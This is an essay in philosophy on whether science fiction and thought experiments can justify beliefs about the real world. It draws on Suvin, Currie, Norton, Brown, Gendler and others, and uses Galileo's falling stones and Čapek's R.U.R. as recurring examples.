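Faster-than-light travel is a hard case for every version of the theory. According to relativity, no amount of energy can bring a ship up to the speed of light. *Five Ways SF Writers Sidestep the Problem of Relativity* (2023) points out that novelists still use faster-than-light ships despite more than a century of evidence for Einstein, and *This is Not a Science Fiction Textbook* lists them among the genre's standard features. A definition that excluded stories with these ships would exclude much of what people call science fiction.

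Suvin can count stories about faster-than-light starships as science fiction because he asks only for ideal possibility outside hard and near-future stories. He also accepts imaginary sciences, such as the new physics of time in Le Guin's *The Dispossessed*, provided they respect scientific method. Freedman can include starships because the stories give them engines and engineers. But it is then hard to say why the flying carpet should be excluded, since it also carries people faster than physics allows. Suvin's complaint was that the folktale makes no pretence that a carpet could fly under gravity. Starship stories do make such a pretence about their ships, and Miéville has the stronger argument on this point.

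Readers may still learn something from a story with such a ship in it. The novelist Iain Banks has said that he set the top speed in his first three science fiction books so that a trip to the far side of the galaxy and back would take about as long as a sailing ship once took to go round the Earth, because that "felt right". No physics supports that speed, but once a writer has fixed it, a reader can ask how a government would control places that its officials need years to visit. Real empires faced that problem in the age of sail, so we can compare the reader's answer with what happened to them.

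The argument about government depends only on the delay, so the false physics that produces the delay does no harm. But if a reader finishes the book believing that people will one day live all over the galaxy, that conclusion depends on the engine working. An impossible novum is therefore harmless when the conclusion doesn't depend on the novum being possible. Suvin's theory gives readers no way to tell when that is the case, so they have to work it out for each conclusion separately.

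### A description or a standard of merit?

Suvin thought that 90 to 95 per cent of what publishers sold as science fiction was perishable stuff, and that critics should judge the genre "from the heights down". He wrote that a space opera with a hero, a princess and a monster "is committing creative suicide". He called the habit of shelving fantasy alongside science fiction "socio-pathological".

Suvin's use of the name is hard to read as neutral classification. The critic Gary Westfahl, whom Canavan quotes, called it a "deliberate attempt to replace" the traditional idea of the genre with Suvin's own. Suvin partly conceded this in 1988, writing that his study was normative, like any other. Canavan defends him by arguing that every critic who picks out the best books applies some standard. He adds that popular writers said similar things about the genre. Asimov, for example, said it teaches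 that many changes are possible and that people can choose among them.

Canavan's defence is fair as literary criticism, but the concession matters a great deal to anyone who wants to know whether science fiction makes readers think. If a book must provoke critical thought to count as science fiction, then all science fiction provokes it by definition, and this is not evidence about actual readers. Most books sold as science fiction may not provoke critical thought at all.

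The standard is also political. Suvin wrote that a novum is "fake" unless it takes part in the historical struggle to free people from alienation, which he understood in Marxist terms. A story about a thriving free-market colony on the moon would presumably fail, however carefully its author had worked out the economics. Suvin may be right about capitalism, but stories can't support a conclusion if they were selected for pointing towards it.

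In a 2014 postscript to *Estrangement and Cognition*, Suvin calls his early essay naive because in it he assumed that history was moving towards socialism and that he could concentrate on literary form. He now holds that we can say what counts as cognition, or as a novum, only from the standpoint of the exploited classes, "as guessed at by the critic". He also withdrew his flat dismissal of fantasy, referring readers to a longer essay from 2000. In *On Understanding Our Needy World Through SF and Utopia/nism*, published by Historical Materialism, he calls his approach "political epistemology", which combines the study of how we understand things with a politics of emancipation.

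A standpoint has some value, since people at the bottom of a society often know things about it that people at the top don't. However, Suvin's candid parenthesis shows the weakness, which is that the critic decides what the exploited would say. Parrinder was already asking in 2000, in *Revisiting Suvin's Poetics of Science Fiction*, whether the revisions had strengthened the theory or quietly undermined it. The theory has become weaker as an account of how readers gain knowledge, because the 1972 version at least gave readers of any politics something to look for, a novum whose consequences the author works out without cheating.

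Some critics would drop this form of definition. Miller (2022), in *Recognizing science fiction*, denies that the genre has any necessary conditions and asks how we still recognise it.

### Estrangement as something to think with

Bartolotta keeps the term but changes its meaning. She observes that Suvin's "cognition" has little to do with what cognitive scientists study, such as perception, memory and language. She proposes describing estrangement through **affordances**, the psychologist James Gibson's name for features of an environment that a living creature can use in some way, as a flat rock can be used for sitting. On this account, the strange element in a story is something a reader can think with.

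Her example is Chiang's "Story of Your Life", in which the linguist Louise Banks learns the written language of visiting aliens. Human physics usually explains events by what came before them. The aliens find it more natural to start from Fermat's principle, which says that light travelling between two points takes the path that needs the least time, as though its destination were set in advance. As Louise learns to write their language, she begins to remember her future, including the death of a daughter she has not yet conceived. She says things like "I remember a conversation we'll have". Bartolotta argues that the language is a tool for both Louise and readers, who can use it to imagine describing the universe by purposes instead of causes.

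Chiang's story mixes sound and unsound ideas, and the concept of an affordance doesn't separate them, because readers can use both equally. Fermat's principle is real physics, and a reader can learn from the story that the same bending of light has two quite different descriptions. But no evidence suggests that learning a language could let anyone remember the future. Bartolotta doesn't claim that affordances separate the two kinds of idea. She says that affordances are open-ended, that other genres have them too, and that her proposal is of limited use as a definition. Her proposal is more modest than Suvin's theory and therefore easier to accept.

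If Suvin is right about the mechanism, a good science fiction story gives readers a premise, lets them follow it, and leaves them inclined to question arrangements they had taken for granted. Fairy tales may well invite this kind of reasoning less often. But two people can reason from the same story and disagree. Hall finds that robot stories both criticise the exploitation of workers and reinforce the idea that workers are machines. In *R.U.R.*, the robots revolt after a scientist, at Helena's urging, makes some of them more like people. One spectator may conclude that nobody should treat workers as equipment, while a factory owner may conclude that the mistake was giving the equipment feelings. Both have gone from the play's world back to their own in the way Suvin describes, but we would have to study real factories to find out which of them is right.

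## Can an invented story justify a belief about the real world?

Suppose the factory owner who saw *R.U.R.* tells a friend that it would be dangerous to give machines feelings, and the friend asks how he knows. The owner can describe what happened in the play, but Čapek made that up, so the owner needs something that connects the play with real machines.

The philosopher Noël Carroll has sorted the case against literary cognitivism into three objections: fiction teaches only banalities, it offers no evidence for what it teaches, and it offers no argument for it. Wolfgang Huemer (2019) takes up these objections in *Engaging with Works of Fiction*.

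### Taking the story out of *Pride and Prejudice*

Jerome Stolnitz's 1992 article "On the Cognitive Triviality of Art" is the best-known statement of the charge that the truths found in art are banal. Stolnitz starts from truths that nobody disputes, such as the inverse square law in physics and the assassination of Caesar in 44 BC, and looks for something comparable in art. He notices that critics often speak of artistic truth but much less often of artistic knowledge. Some people believe the findings of science and others distrust them, but we never hear of "artistic believers".

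Stolnitz's test case is Jane Austen's *Pride and Prejudice*, in which Elizabeth Bennet and Mr Darcy misjudge each other for much of the book. Vidmar (2019) follows his argument step by step in *Literature and Truth*. Stolnitz first considers the claim that pride and prejudice keep apart two attractive people living in Hertfordshire in Regency England. This only summarises the plot, and the two people never existed. He then removes the place and period, which leaves "Stubborn pride and ignorant prejudice keep attractive people apart". This claim is about real people, but it omits the manners and morals that made Elizabeth and Darcy behave as they did, and hardly anyone needed Austen to tell them. It is also unclear whether the claim applies to all of us, most of us or a few.

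Vidmar replies that a truth can be worth having even if we could have learned it elsewhere. She can find out that there is no milk by opening the fridge, asking her sister or remembering that she used the last bottle, and the fact is just as useful each time. She also thinks Stolnitz takes the wrong truths from novels. Readers of Theodore Dreiser's *An American Tragedy* in 1925 already knew that abortion was illegal. But many had probably never compared how it was judged in different classes, and Dreiser gave them a chance to notice that the same act counted as a "dreadful crime" for a poor couple and a mistake for an unfortunate girl from a rich family.

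Her answer about numbers is less convincing. She says that human life has no universal laws, so some unhappily married women have affairs, as Emma Bovary does, and others don't. That is true, but we learn very little if we learn only that some of them have affairs.

Stolnitz's procedure gives a different result for *R.U.R.* If we take out the robots, we get something like "workers resent employers who treat them as equipment", which is as banal as anything he found in Austen. If we leave them in, the claim is that artificial workers with feelings would turn on their makers, which isn't banal, but nothing in the audience's own lives supports it. Science fiction can often avoid banality, but mostly by making claims that are harder to justify.

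### No evidence and no argument

Stolnitz also wrote that art "never confirms its truths". Readers of Dickens could learn that estate lawsuits moved very slowly through the Court of Chancery, but they could have found this out without the novel, as with Eco's history. Novels can also contradict each other without anyone having to withdraw one. Vidmar's example is *Uncle Tom's Cabin* and *Gone with the Wind*, which give incompatible pictures of slavery in the American South.

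The best reply probably comes from David Lewis, in a passage that García-Carpintero (2016) quotes in *Recent Debates on Learning from Fiction*. Lewis granted that fiction can't replace other evidence, but he thought that people who have lived for a while have plenty of evidence they have never used. A story makes some proposition obviously true of its characters, the reader wonders whether it is also true in life, and sometimes "to ask the question is to know the answer". Someone who has watched several friends misjudge people who offended them may need only read Austen's novel to see the pattern. She ends up with a new belief that is justified by what she saw her friends do, not by the novel itself.

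Whether a story can justify a belief about the real world depends on what the reader has experienced. Readers can compare a proud character with proud people they have met, but nobody in Čapek's audience had met an artificial worker. People now use AI systems every day, so they can compare a fictional chatbot with a real one, but they have not yet encountered a machine that surpasses people at everything.

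The objection about arguments is too sweeping, because some stories do work as arguments. Plumer mentions that Carroll reads Graham Greene's *The Third Man* as a counterexample to the principle that one ought to put loyalty to a friend above loyalty to a cause. In the story, a writer in post-war Vienna learns that his friend has been selling diluted penicillin, which has maimed and killed children, and he eventually helps the police. If we think he is right to help them, the principle fails. The friend never existed, but a moral principle meant to cover every case has to cover invented ones too.

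One invented case can't establish a general claim. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum finds in Henry James's *The Golden Bowl* "something like a persuasive argument" that infidelity and failures of response are more or less inevitable even in the best love. But another novelist could have written about a couple who never fail each other. And if a claim is about what people or machines actually do, even a counterexample has to be real. For example, the robots that rebel in Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* don't refute the claim that all robots obey their makers.

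It can also be hard to tell what a story is an argument for. García-Carpintero discusses a very short story by Julio Cortázar in which a man reads a novel about a murder plot and turns out to be its victim. García-Carpintero takes the story to show that a work of fiction could have entirely true contents. He admits that Cortázar probably meant something close to the opposite, that some works we take for fiction are not fiction. A long novel usually leaves many more conclusions to choose from.

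### Do critics care about truth?

In *Truth, Fiction, and Literature* (1994), Peter Lamarque and Stein Haugom Olsen argued that readers do not value literature for the truth of its themes. Lamarque restates the view in a review of Gregory Currie's *Imagining and Knowing*. A critic who finds the theme "hope springs eternal" in a novel will discuss how it emerges from the details of the story. If another novel has the theme that hopelessness prevails, the critic sees no conflict to resolve, and it would be absurd to wait for psychologists to settle the matter before judging the two books.

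This describes a lot of criticism, but critics do sometimes care. Salman Rushdie complained that the film *Slumdog Millionaire* "piles impossibility on impossibility". Vidmar thinks it would be implausible to talk about mistakes in science fiction novels, but Lem's two questions about kemmer come close to pointing some out. Heinlein thought a story should not violate any established fact. In any case, Lamarque and Olsen are explaining what makes a book good, so a reader who wants to know whether hope usually returns can still ask whether a novel has given them any reason to think it does.

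### Currie's demand for evidence

Currie also led the work on *Fail Safe* and *Bring Up the Bodies* discussed earlier. His *Imagining and Knowing* (2020) moved the dispute from what novels contain to how they affect readers. He doesn't deny that we can learn from fiction, and in his *Reply to Abell's and Gilmore's comments* he jokes that he "never tired, apparently, of hedging" on this. But in his introduction to an online *Book Symposium*, he says that people who believe in such learning owe us "better arguments, and better evidence". As Kjeldgaard-Christiansen (2020) explains in another review of the book, Currie sees a double standard. We expect people who say that fiction corrupts its readers to produce evidence, but whole books praise its power to improve them without any.

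Currie gives several reasons to doubt that fiction can justify beliefs about the real world. Novelists' claims face nothing comparable to peer review or experiment, and publishers and prize juries care much less about truth than scientific institutions do. A novelist's views on love are usually too vague to refute. Readers absorbed in a story are not very vigilant, and their sense of having learned something is unreliable because people can have it even when they are wrong. Currie remarks in Ichino's (2024) *Conversation with Greg Currie* that we would never accept such impressions as evidence that pupils learn from their lessons.

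He also worries that novels make it easy to be certain about what characters think, which could make us overconfident about real people. We could become overconfident about machines in the same way. A novelist can tell us that a robot means well, but with a real AI system we have to work that out from its behaviour and from whatever researchers can measure inside it.

Currie suggests that learning from fiction may itself be a kind of pretence. Readers already pretend that the characters are real, so perhaps they also pretend to be learning about life. Kjeldgaard-Christiansen finds this the weakest argument in Currie's book, and he seems to be right. People who think they have learned from Tolstoy don't believe they are pretending, and a person can learn something while pretending. Children who play at keeping a shop, for example, can get better at arithmetic.

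Brian Boyd, in *Learning from Fiction?*, replies that Currie makes science sound too safe. Scientists try for bold discoveries, which often overturn ideas that seemed secure and may later be overturned themselves. Fiction, he says, is also tested by the intuitions of audiences, the expertise of critics and competition from other storytellers. David Sloan Wilson, for instance, answered Ayn Rand's *Atlas Shrugged* with his own novel, *Atlas Hugged*.

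A bold scientific theory has to survive observations that its author doesn't control. Wilson's novel can expose what Rand's left out, but it faces no such test, so it can't show which of them is right about selfishness. Readers' reactions are a better test. If thousands of readers find a jealous husband convincing, that is some evidence that the portrayal is accurate, because most of them have known jealous people. Their agreement that a superhuman machine is convincing is much weaker evidence, since they may have picked up their idea of one from other stories.

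In her commentary for the same *Book Symposium*, Elisabeth Schellekens questions what Currie wants to measure. She suggests that we learn from years of reading rather than from a single book, and that what we gain depends heavily on what we bring to it. Asking what someone learned from *Anna Karenina* may be like asking a friend what she learned in 1998. Currie answers that slow effects are still effects. We can't measure what one cigarette does, but we know something about the harm of smoking one to four cigarettes a day.

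He also distinguishes between learning from a book and learning by reading it. He learned how little talent he had for recursive functions by reading a textbook on the subject, but that is not a merit of the textbook. Similarly, the official who checked the real safeguards after seeing *Fail Safe* learned something by watching the film, not from it.

In her review of *Imagining and Knowing*, Eileen John (2021) responds to Currie's view that arguments for learning from fiction should take account of the best experimental psychology. She calls the book "bracing, salutary" but reports strong disagreement. Currie's view seems reasonable for a claim that novels make people kinder, and he has since helped to reanalyse 130 studies, which together point to small cognitive benefits from reading fiction. It is less clear what an experiment could show about whether someone better understands what slavery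 is. Currie accepts that philosophers have to help decide what should count as learning.

### Taking an author's word for it

Cognitivists have proposed several ways a reader might still gain a justified belief. The simplest is to trust the author. Vidmar treats a novelist as an informant, whom readers should not trust blindly. In a version by Anna Ichino and Currie, which García-Carpintero describes, readers take the way a work is written as a sign of what its author seriously believes. If they also have some reason to think the author reliable on that subject, they have some reason to think the belief is true. A viewer might learn about Russian society this way from Andrey Zvyagintsev's film *Leviathan*.

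The philosopher Elizabeth Fricker objects that fiction writers only hint at claims about the real world. Suppose Peter asks Sally whether John will join them for dinner, and Sally says that John has had dinner. Peter infers that John won't come, but Fricker thinks Peter is responsible for that inference because he drew it himself. Readers can go wrong this way. Javier Marías mocked people who thought he was the narrator of his novel *All Souls*, though the two differed in several ways. But Peter is probably right about John. Fricker's objection gives readers a reason to be careful, but it doesn't show that their inferences can never be justified.

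Testimony is much weaker when the subject has never existed, because nobody has been in a position to know about it. Readers could learn a good deal about present AI systems from a novel by an engineer who builds them. But her account of a far more advanced machine would be a guess, perhaps a well-informed one. Readers would have to work out whether she believed it or needed it for the plot, so asking her would be a better way to learn her opinion.

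### Knowing what it is like, and noticing people

A story might instead acquaint readers with an experience. Huemer doubts that words can do this in the strict sense. He uses Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who knows everything about the physiology of colour vision but has never seen a colour. When she first sees a ripe tomato, she seems to learn what red looks like. If she couldn't learn this from all her scientific knowledge, she couldn't learn it from a poem about tomatoes either.

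Some works avoid this problem by giving the audience the experience instead of describing it. Plumer cites Rafe McGregor's example of *Romeo and Juliet*, which opens with Romeo in love with Rosaline. As Romeo forgets her, the audience does too. Page, in *Literary Appreciation and the Reconfiguration of Understanding*, finds something similar in Austen's *Emma*. Austen tells most of the story from Emma's point of view, so readers can easily share her belief that Mr Elton is courting her friend Harriet, when he is courting Emma.

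A science fiction writer could lead readers to mistake a machine for a human, as Helena does in *R.U.R.*, and they would then know what that mistake is like. But no reader can become a robot or enter kemmer, as the Gethenians do in *The Left Hand of Darkness*. Currie says we have no evidence about how imagined experiences relate to real ones, even for something like prison. A former prisoner, though, could read a prison novel and say whether it matched their experience.

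Nussbaum argues that novels train moral perception, the ability to notice what matters about particular people. She thinks Dickens's *Hard Times* makes readers acknowledge factory workers as people "with complex loves and aspirations and a rich inner world". She says we need such books because we "have never lived enough." Plumer replies that a well-written biography could do the same. He also mentions the argument that Primo Levi's account of a Nazi concentration camp may arouse more sympathy because it isn't fiction.

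Dickens can teach readers in the way Nussbaum describes only if he noticed something real and they go on to notice it in real workers. Victorian factory workers had inner lives whether or not anyone wrote about them, but Čapek's later robots have feelings only because he gave them some. A spectator who becomes quicker to see feelings in real machines may be perceptive or wrong, depending on whether those machines have feelings.

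### Concepts and understanding

Carroll and John make a more modest claim. Carroll holds that stories can clarify concepts and principles we already have. A reader has to believe that murder is wrong to follow *Crime and Punishment*, and may finish it with a better grasp of what that belief involves. According to Page, John argued in a 1998 paper that literature gives readers chances to fine-tune their conceptual knowledge. Page thinks cognitivists have made their claims more modest partly to avoid the old objections. If a reader only refines something she already knows, the complaint that the novel gave her no evidence is much weaker.

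An imaginary case can justify a belief about the real world. Čapek's first robots can think and remember but want nothing, and we can ask whether they are slaves. Someone who believes that slavery is wrong only because it frustrates what people want must conclude that Domin's factory wrongs nobody. If that seems mistaken to them, their account of slavery may have a gap, even though no such robots exist. They should be a little careful, though, because human actors play the robots, and it is hard to watch a person treated as equipment without feeling that something is wrong.

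Readers may also learn about themselves. Köppe and Langkau argue that fiction easily makes us aware of our own attitudes, and that this is an important way to learn what we are like. This self-knowledge too could come from a story about something impossible, because it concerns the reader rather than the story's subject. But Currie thinks we feel only "quasi-pity", an imaginative counterpart of pity, for Desdemona in *Othello*. If so, someone who weeps for a robot on stage has not necessarily learned how they would treat a real one.

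Page thinks a novel can go beyond refinement and reorganise a reader's understanding of a whole subject. In *Emma*, the heroine misjudges others because her hopes distort what she sees before she has begun to reason. A reader who had blamed such mistakes on bad reasoning could use this idea to make sense of many misunderstandings in her own life, including ones quite unlike Emma's. In Catherine Elgin's related account, stories exemplify features of the world that we might otherwise overlook.

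Page adds that a person understands a subject well only if the features they treat as central are central to it. For misjudgement, readers can check whether they are by thinking of people they know, and psychologists can test it, but neither can yet check directly for superhuman machines. A spectator might leave *R.U.R.* convinced that everything depends on whether machines have feelings, and answer every question about AI on that basis, even if real systems were dangerous or safe for other reasons.

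The understanding a story offers is easier to check when its invented subject is close to something people have studied. Robert Harris's novel *Fatherland* is set in 1964, in a world where Germany won the war in Europe. Plumer points out that historians also reason about what might have happened, so they have facts and standards for judging Harris's version. The people in Ursula K. Le Guin's *The Left Hand of Darkness* regularly change sex, and no obvious discipline studies such people. Plumer concludes that the novel may offer something we can't get anywhere else, but it also means that no experts have facts and standards for judging Le Guin's version.

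## How can a thought experiment produce knowledge without new observation?

No expert can check what Le Guin says about Gethen, but physicists have also drawn conclusions from imagined situations, and some of those conclusions were right. This is puzzling because experimenters normally learn about nature by observing it. The philosopher of science John Norton points out in *Why Thought Experiments do not Transcend Empiricism* that someone who only imagines an experiment doesn't observe nature. Philosophers have proposed several explanations, which they often test on Galileo's argument about falling stones.

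### Two stones and a string

Aristotle held that bodies fall at speeds proportional to their weight. In Galileo's *Two New Sciences* (1638), his spokesman Salviati supposes that a large stone falls with a speed of eight and a small one with a speed of four. He then imagines tying them together. The small stone should slow the large one, and the large one should speed up the small one, so the pair should fall at a speed between four and eight. But the pair is heavier than the large stone alone, so by Aristotle's rule it should fall faster than eight. Since it can't do both, Salviati concludes that large and small bodies of the same material fall at the same speed.

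Palmieri (2005) draws on notes that Galileo wrote in about 1634–35 and suspects that the published version of the thought experiment is a tidied account of how he reached his conclusion. Philosophers mostly argue about the published version.

The contradiction shows only that Aristotle's rule can't be right if tied stones behave as Salviati says. To conclude that the stones fall equally fast, Galileo needs two assumptions. One is that a joined pair never falls faster than its faster part or slower than its slower part. The other is that speed depends on weight alone. Two one-pound stones fall at the same speed separately, so by the first assumption they also fall at that speed when tied together. By the second, a single two-pound stone must fall at that speed too. Adding another one-pound stone gives the same result for three pounds, and the argument can be repeated for any number of pounds,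 or started again with ounces.

Both assumptions are about the world, and the second isn't always true. James Robert Brown notes in *Why Thought Experiments Transcend Empiricism* that a cannon ball dropped through air lands before a musket ball. The effect of air resistance depends on size as well as weight, so a musket ball tied to a cannon ball would slow it slightly, even though the pair is heavier. Brown also imagines a world where red things fall faster than blue ones. Galileo's argument would not refute that, because two red things tied together are no redder than one.

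Gold could also fall slightly faster than aluminium, and a lump of each glued together could fall at a speed in between, without any contradiction. In the 1980s some physicists proposed a "fifth force" that would have had roughly this effect. Galileo's thought experiment could not rule out such a force, so others had to look for it with instruments, and they did not find it.

### Norton's picturesque arguments

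Norton thinks Galileo's thought experiment is just an argument with illustrative details added. He is an empiricist, who thinks all our knowledge of the world comes from experience. On his view, pure thought can only transform what we already know, and argument is the only reliable way to do that. Salviati could have used a brick and a pebble instead of two stones without changing the result. Norton calls such details "epistemically neutral", so they don't support the conclusion. He says he has managed to rewrite every scientific thought experiment he has tried as an argument, and he challenges his opponents to find one that he can't.

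Norton's view also explains how thought experiments go wrong. Suppose a helicopter rotor pushes down a mass *m* of air every second at speed *v*, which gives a lift of *mv*. If we double its radius, it sweeps four times the area. If we also halve its rate of turning, the air moves at *v*/2, so the rotor pushes down 2*m* of air every second and the lift is still 2*m* × *v*/2 = *mv*. If we repeat this forever, we end up with an infinitely large rotor that lifts the helicopter without turning. But if we start with a motionless rotor of ordinary size, it gives no lift however many times we double its size. Norton traces the mistake in the first version to the jump to infinity, since lift needs moving air and by then none is moving.

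Brown objects that being able to rewrite a thought experiment as an argument doesn't prove that it works as one. Bigger people contain more molecules, so we could replace every judgement of size with a count of molecules, but we judge size by looking. This is a fair point about psychology, but it matters less for justification, because someone who doubts Galileo's conclusion can still ask what supports it, and the rewritten argument provides an answer. *Norton and the Logic of Thought Experiments* (2016) raises another objection, that an empiricist can't say a thought experiment is justified, in any deep sense, by its logical form.

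If Norton is right, the factory owner who came out of *R.U.R.* afraid of machines with feelings should be able to give his reasons without mentioning the play. He might say that people resent employers who treat them as equipment, and that machines with feelings would too. The play may have helped him think of this argument, but its island, characters and plot add no support to it. The weak point is the comparison between machines and people, which is easier to notice once he has written the argument down.

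### Seeing a law of nature

Brown thinks a few thought experiments, including Galileo's, let us grasp a law of nature directly. Galileo used no new data to move from Aristotle's theory to his own, and logic alone didn't force the result on him, since how fast things fall might have depended on their colour. Brown compares this to mathematics, where the logician Kurt Gödel believed we have something like perception of abstract objects. If laws of nature are abstract too, as Brown believes, perhaps the mind can perceive them in a similar way. He accepts that this kind of perception can be mistaken, as eyesight can.

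One of Brown's examples is a picture that proves 1 + 2 + … + *n* = *n*²/2 + *n*/2. Rows of one, two, three and so on up to *n* unit squares are stacked to make a staircase, and a line is drawn from corner to corner. The line cuts off a triangle with half the area of an *n*-by-*n* square, and the *n* half-squares left over along the steps make up the rest. The picture shows only one value of *n*, but people can see that the formula holds for all of them. Norton would say they are relying on a standard proof by mathematical induction, which shows that if a formula holds for one number it also holds for the next. When Brown asks audiences of mathematicians whether they see induction in the picture, about half say they do.

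Norton's main objection is that we don't know when a perception of laws is likely to fail, whereas we know that our eyes do badly in weak light and that covering one eye spoils our sense of depth. Brown's example of colour also seems to count against him. If the way things fall could have depended on their colour or material, Galileo must have learned that it doesn't, presumably from experience.

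On Brown's view, a story could produce knowledge if it let readers see a law, but he thinks only a small number of thought experiments do this. A spectator at *R.U.R.* might feel she can see that machines with feelings must rebel, but she would have no way to tell whether she was seeing a law or applying a habit of thinking about people.

### Stored experience and confused concepts

The physicist Ernst Mach thought that we pick up much "instinctive knowledge" from experience without putting it into words, and that thought experiments draw it out. He liked an example from the Flemish engineer Simon Stevin, in which a chain lies over a wedge with two frictionless slopes, one steeper than the other. It is hard to say whether the chain will slide. Stevin joined the ends with extra links hanging underneath to make a loop. If the loop slid at all, it would slide forever, because an identical link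 would take the place of each one that moved. We are sure this can't happen, so the loop must stay still. The extra links pull equally on both ends, so the chain must have been in balance without them.

Galileo's stones fit this account well. Anyone who has run a three-legged race knows that a slow partner holds back a fast one. But people had also seen stones fall faster than leaves, which made Aristotle's rule plausible. Stored experience therefore supports both sides of the contradiction, and Mach needs to explain how we know which part to trust. Norton fits Mach into his own view by treating stored experience as a source of premises.

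On Mach's account, a vivid scene could be useful because it may bring out knowledge that a bare statement would not. Lewis thought stories do this too. But *R.U.R.* could bring out only what its audience knew about people, even when the question was about robots.

Thomas Kuhn argued in a 1964 essay that thought experiments can teach scientists about their own concepts. Some of Galileo's thought experiments forced Aristotelians to distinguish a body's average speed from its speed at a given moment, which they had treated as one idea. The tied stones might expose a similar confusion, because Aristotle's rule gives each body its own speed but leaves unclear whether a tied pair counts as one body or two. Norton replies that many thought experiments only work out a result within an accepted theory, without changing any concepts. He adds that ordinary arguments can change concepts too. Bertrand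 Russell, for example, overturned the old idea of a set by asking whether the set of all sets that are not members of themselves is a member of itself.

Kuhn's account is probably the most favourable of these to stories about strange minds. The robots at the start of *R.U.R.* can think but want nothing. A spectator who had always assumed that thinking and wanting go together may realise that they are separate ideas, and no real robot has to exist for her to be right. But she wouldn't learn from this whether engineers could build a machine that had one without the other.

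### Running the scene in the mind

The philosopher Tamar Szabó Gendler thinks that Norton's argument leaves an Aristotelian too many ways to avoid its conclusion. An Aristotelian could reply that the tied pair is partly one body and partly two, and that its speed depends on how tightly the string holds it together. This is logically possible, but when we picture two actual stones, it is hard to believe that tightening the knot would make them fall faster. In *Galileo and the indispensability of scientific thought experiment* (1998), Gendler concludes that reasoning about particular things in an imagined scene can justify beliefs that a straightforward argument from the same information could not.

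Norton asks why we should trust what we picture. If we trust it because we have seen that knots don't affect how fast things fall, we can add that observation to the argument as a premise. He seems right about what supports the conclusion, but Gendler may be right about how people reach it, because few would think to state a premise about knots before picturing a knot.

Nancy Nersessian and Nenad Miščević developed the related idea that a thought experimenter builds a **mental model**, an inner stand-in for a situation, and changes it to see what happens. Borstner and Todorović place this view between Norton's and Brown's, because on this view we get new information by manipulating old information in ways that an argument would not fully capture. Gendler asks readers whether four elephants would fit in a neighbour's living room with the furniture removed. Most of us answer by picturing the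 room rather than multiplying lengths.

Norton thinks that a mental model is reliable only if it uses a pattern that fits the world, and that such a pattern works like a rule of logic. For example, if a fork is to the left of a plate and a knife is to the right of the plate, we can picture them and see that the fork is to the left of the knife. This works because space is arranged that way. Norton also imagines an electric motor turning a generator whose current runs back to the motor, with a meter that shows power left over. This machine is easy to picture, but it would violate the conservation of energy.

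If mental models produce knowledge, narrative could matter a great deal, because a story can supply the details readers need to build a model. We have good patterns for rooms and cutlery because we use them every day, but our patterns for minds come mostly from people and a few animals. A reader who uses these to model a superhuman machine may get it wrong from the start, and more detail about the machine's adventures won't correct the pattern.

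Timothy Williamson offers a less exotic account in *The Philosophy of Philosophy* (2007). He thinks thought experiments use the same ability we constantly use to judge what would have happened if things had been different. In one of his examples, you see a rock slide down a mountain and stop in a bush, and you judge that without the bush it would have ended up in the lake. We would often get into trouble if we were bad at such judgments. Judging how two tied stones would fall is a similar task.

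But we are good at judging imagined cases partly because we learn from experience when we are wrong. Novelists and their readers have often learned this way about people but never about superhuman machines, so we may be much worse at judging what such a machine would do in a story.

### When can imagination be trusted?

Amy Kind argues in *Imagining Under Constraints* (2016) that we can learn about the world from imagination if we constrain it by what we already know. Her **reality constraint** requires us to imagine things as they are, except for whatever we are deliberately changing. Her **change constraint** requires us to follow that change through to its consequences, whether or not we like them. Her examples are Nikola Tesla, who said he could run a machine in his head before building it, and Temple Grandin, who designs equipment for handling livestock and tests it in her imagination.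 Both knew a great deal about how such equipment behaves and could check their predictions by building it.

In *Imagination is a powerful tool*, Kind suggests that writers arguably imagine best when they set wide limits or none at all, whereas someone solving a real problem has to let the situation limit what they imagine. She admits that it can be very hard to know which limits to keep. Jones and Schoonen, in *Embodied Constraints on Imagination*, add that the limits can't be entirely under our control, or we could choose the ones that gave the answer we wanted. Brunetière said something similar about Zola.

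Stuart (2020), in *Productive Anarchy of Scientific Imagination*, objects that any set of constraints will rule out either too much or too little. An educated person in 1600 who imagined the falling stones within the limits of accepted knowledge might have kept Aristotle's rule, since it was part of that knowledge. With Norton's motor, the constraints can rule out too little, because people who have forgotten about the conservation of energy won't notice that the motor violates it. So constraints help only if they are true and we remember to apply them. Kind's account is therefore less of a recipe than it may seem, but it is still useful because we can ask which facts constrained any imagined case.

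Čapek could base much of *R.U.R.* on known facts, such as how factories cut costs. But he was free to decide what a robot would want once it had feelings, because nobody knew any facts that settled it.

### Cases too far from home

Kathleen Wilkes argued in *Real People* (1988) that philosophers' thought experiments often change so much about the world that they lose the background they need. She was criticizing the literature on personal identity, which is full of people who swap brains or divide in two. If people split like amoebae, for example, would both halves be the original person? Wilkes asks how often people split, whether they can foresee it, and whether they can prevent it. In a world where it happened regularly, marriage, property and punishment would all be different, and the concept of a person might be too. We can't just ask what we would say about such a case, because the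 people in that world would not be much like us.

Galileo's thought experiment passes Wilkes's test easily, because tying two stones together changes nothing else about stones. Thought experiments about minds pass less easily. If we imagine a machine that thinks a thousand times faster than a person and can copy itself, we don't know which ordinary facts about thinking and wanting would still hold. But Wilkes's objection doesn't rule out every strange case. Someone who claims that all thinking things must have desires is making a claim about strange minds too, so it is reasonable to ask whether they have considered a mind without desires.

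Daniel Dennett coined the term "intuition pump" in 1980 for thought experiments that work by provoking a strong reaction. He was criticising John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. Dennett thought readers agreed because they pictured something like a man leafing through a manual, when a program that could hold such a conversation would be enormously more complicated.

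Dennett used many intuition pumps himself and didn't want philosophers to give them up. He advised them to "turn the knobs", changing the details one at a time to see whether their reaction stays the same. If the reaction to Searle's Chinese room disappears when the man inside works a million times faster, then it depended on his slowness, which has no obvious connection to understanding. Spectators of *R.U.R.* could usefully do the same by asking whether they would still pity robots that looked like filing cabinets.

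### Do experts' verdicts hold still?

If a thought experiment is a good source of evidence, people's verdicts should not depend on something irrelevant, such as which case they see first. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) tested this in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning* with professional philosophers, other academics and people outside universities. One pair of cases concerned a runaway boxcar about to kill five people. In Switch, a bystander diverts it onto a side track, where it kills one person. In Push, a bystander stops it by shoving a heavy person in front of it, which kills that person. Respondents rated how good or bad each action was on a seven-point scale.

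Schwitzgebel (2011) gives the percentages who rated the two actions the same:

| Group | Switch shown first | Push shown first |
|---|---|---|
| Non-academics | 53% | 68% |
| Academics outside philosophy | 55% | 71% |
| Professional philosophers | 54% | 73% |
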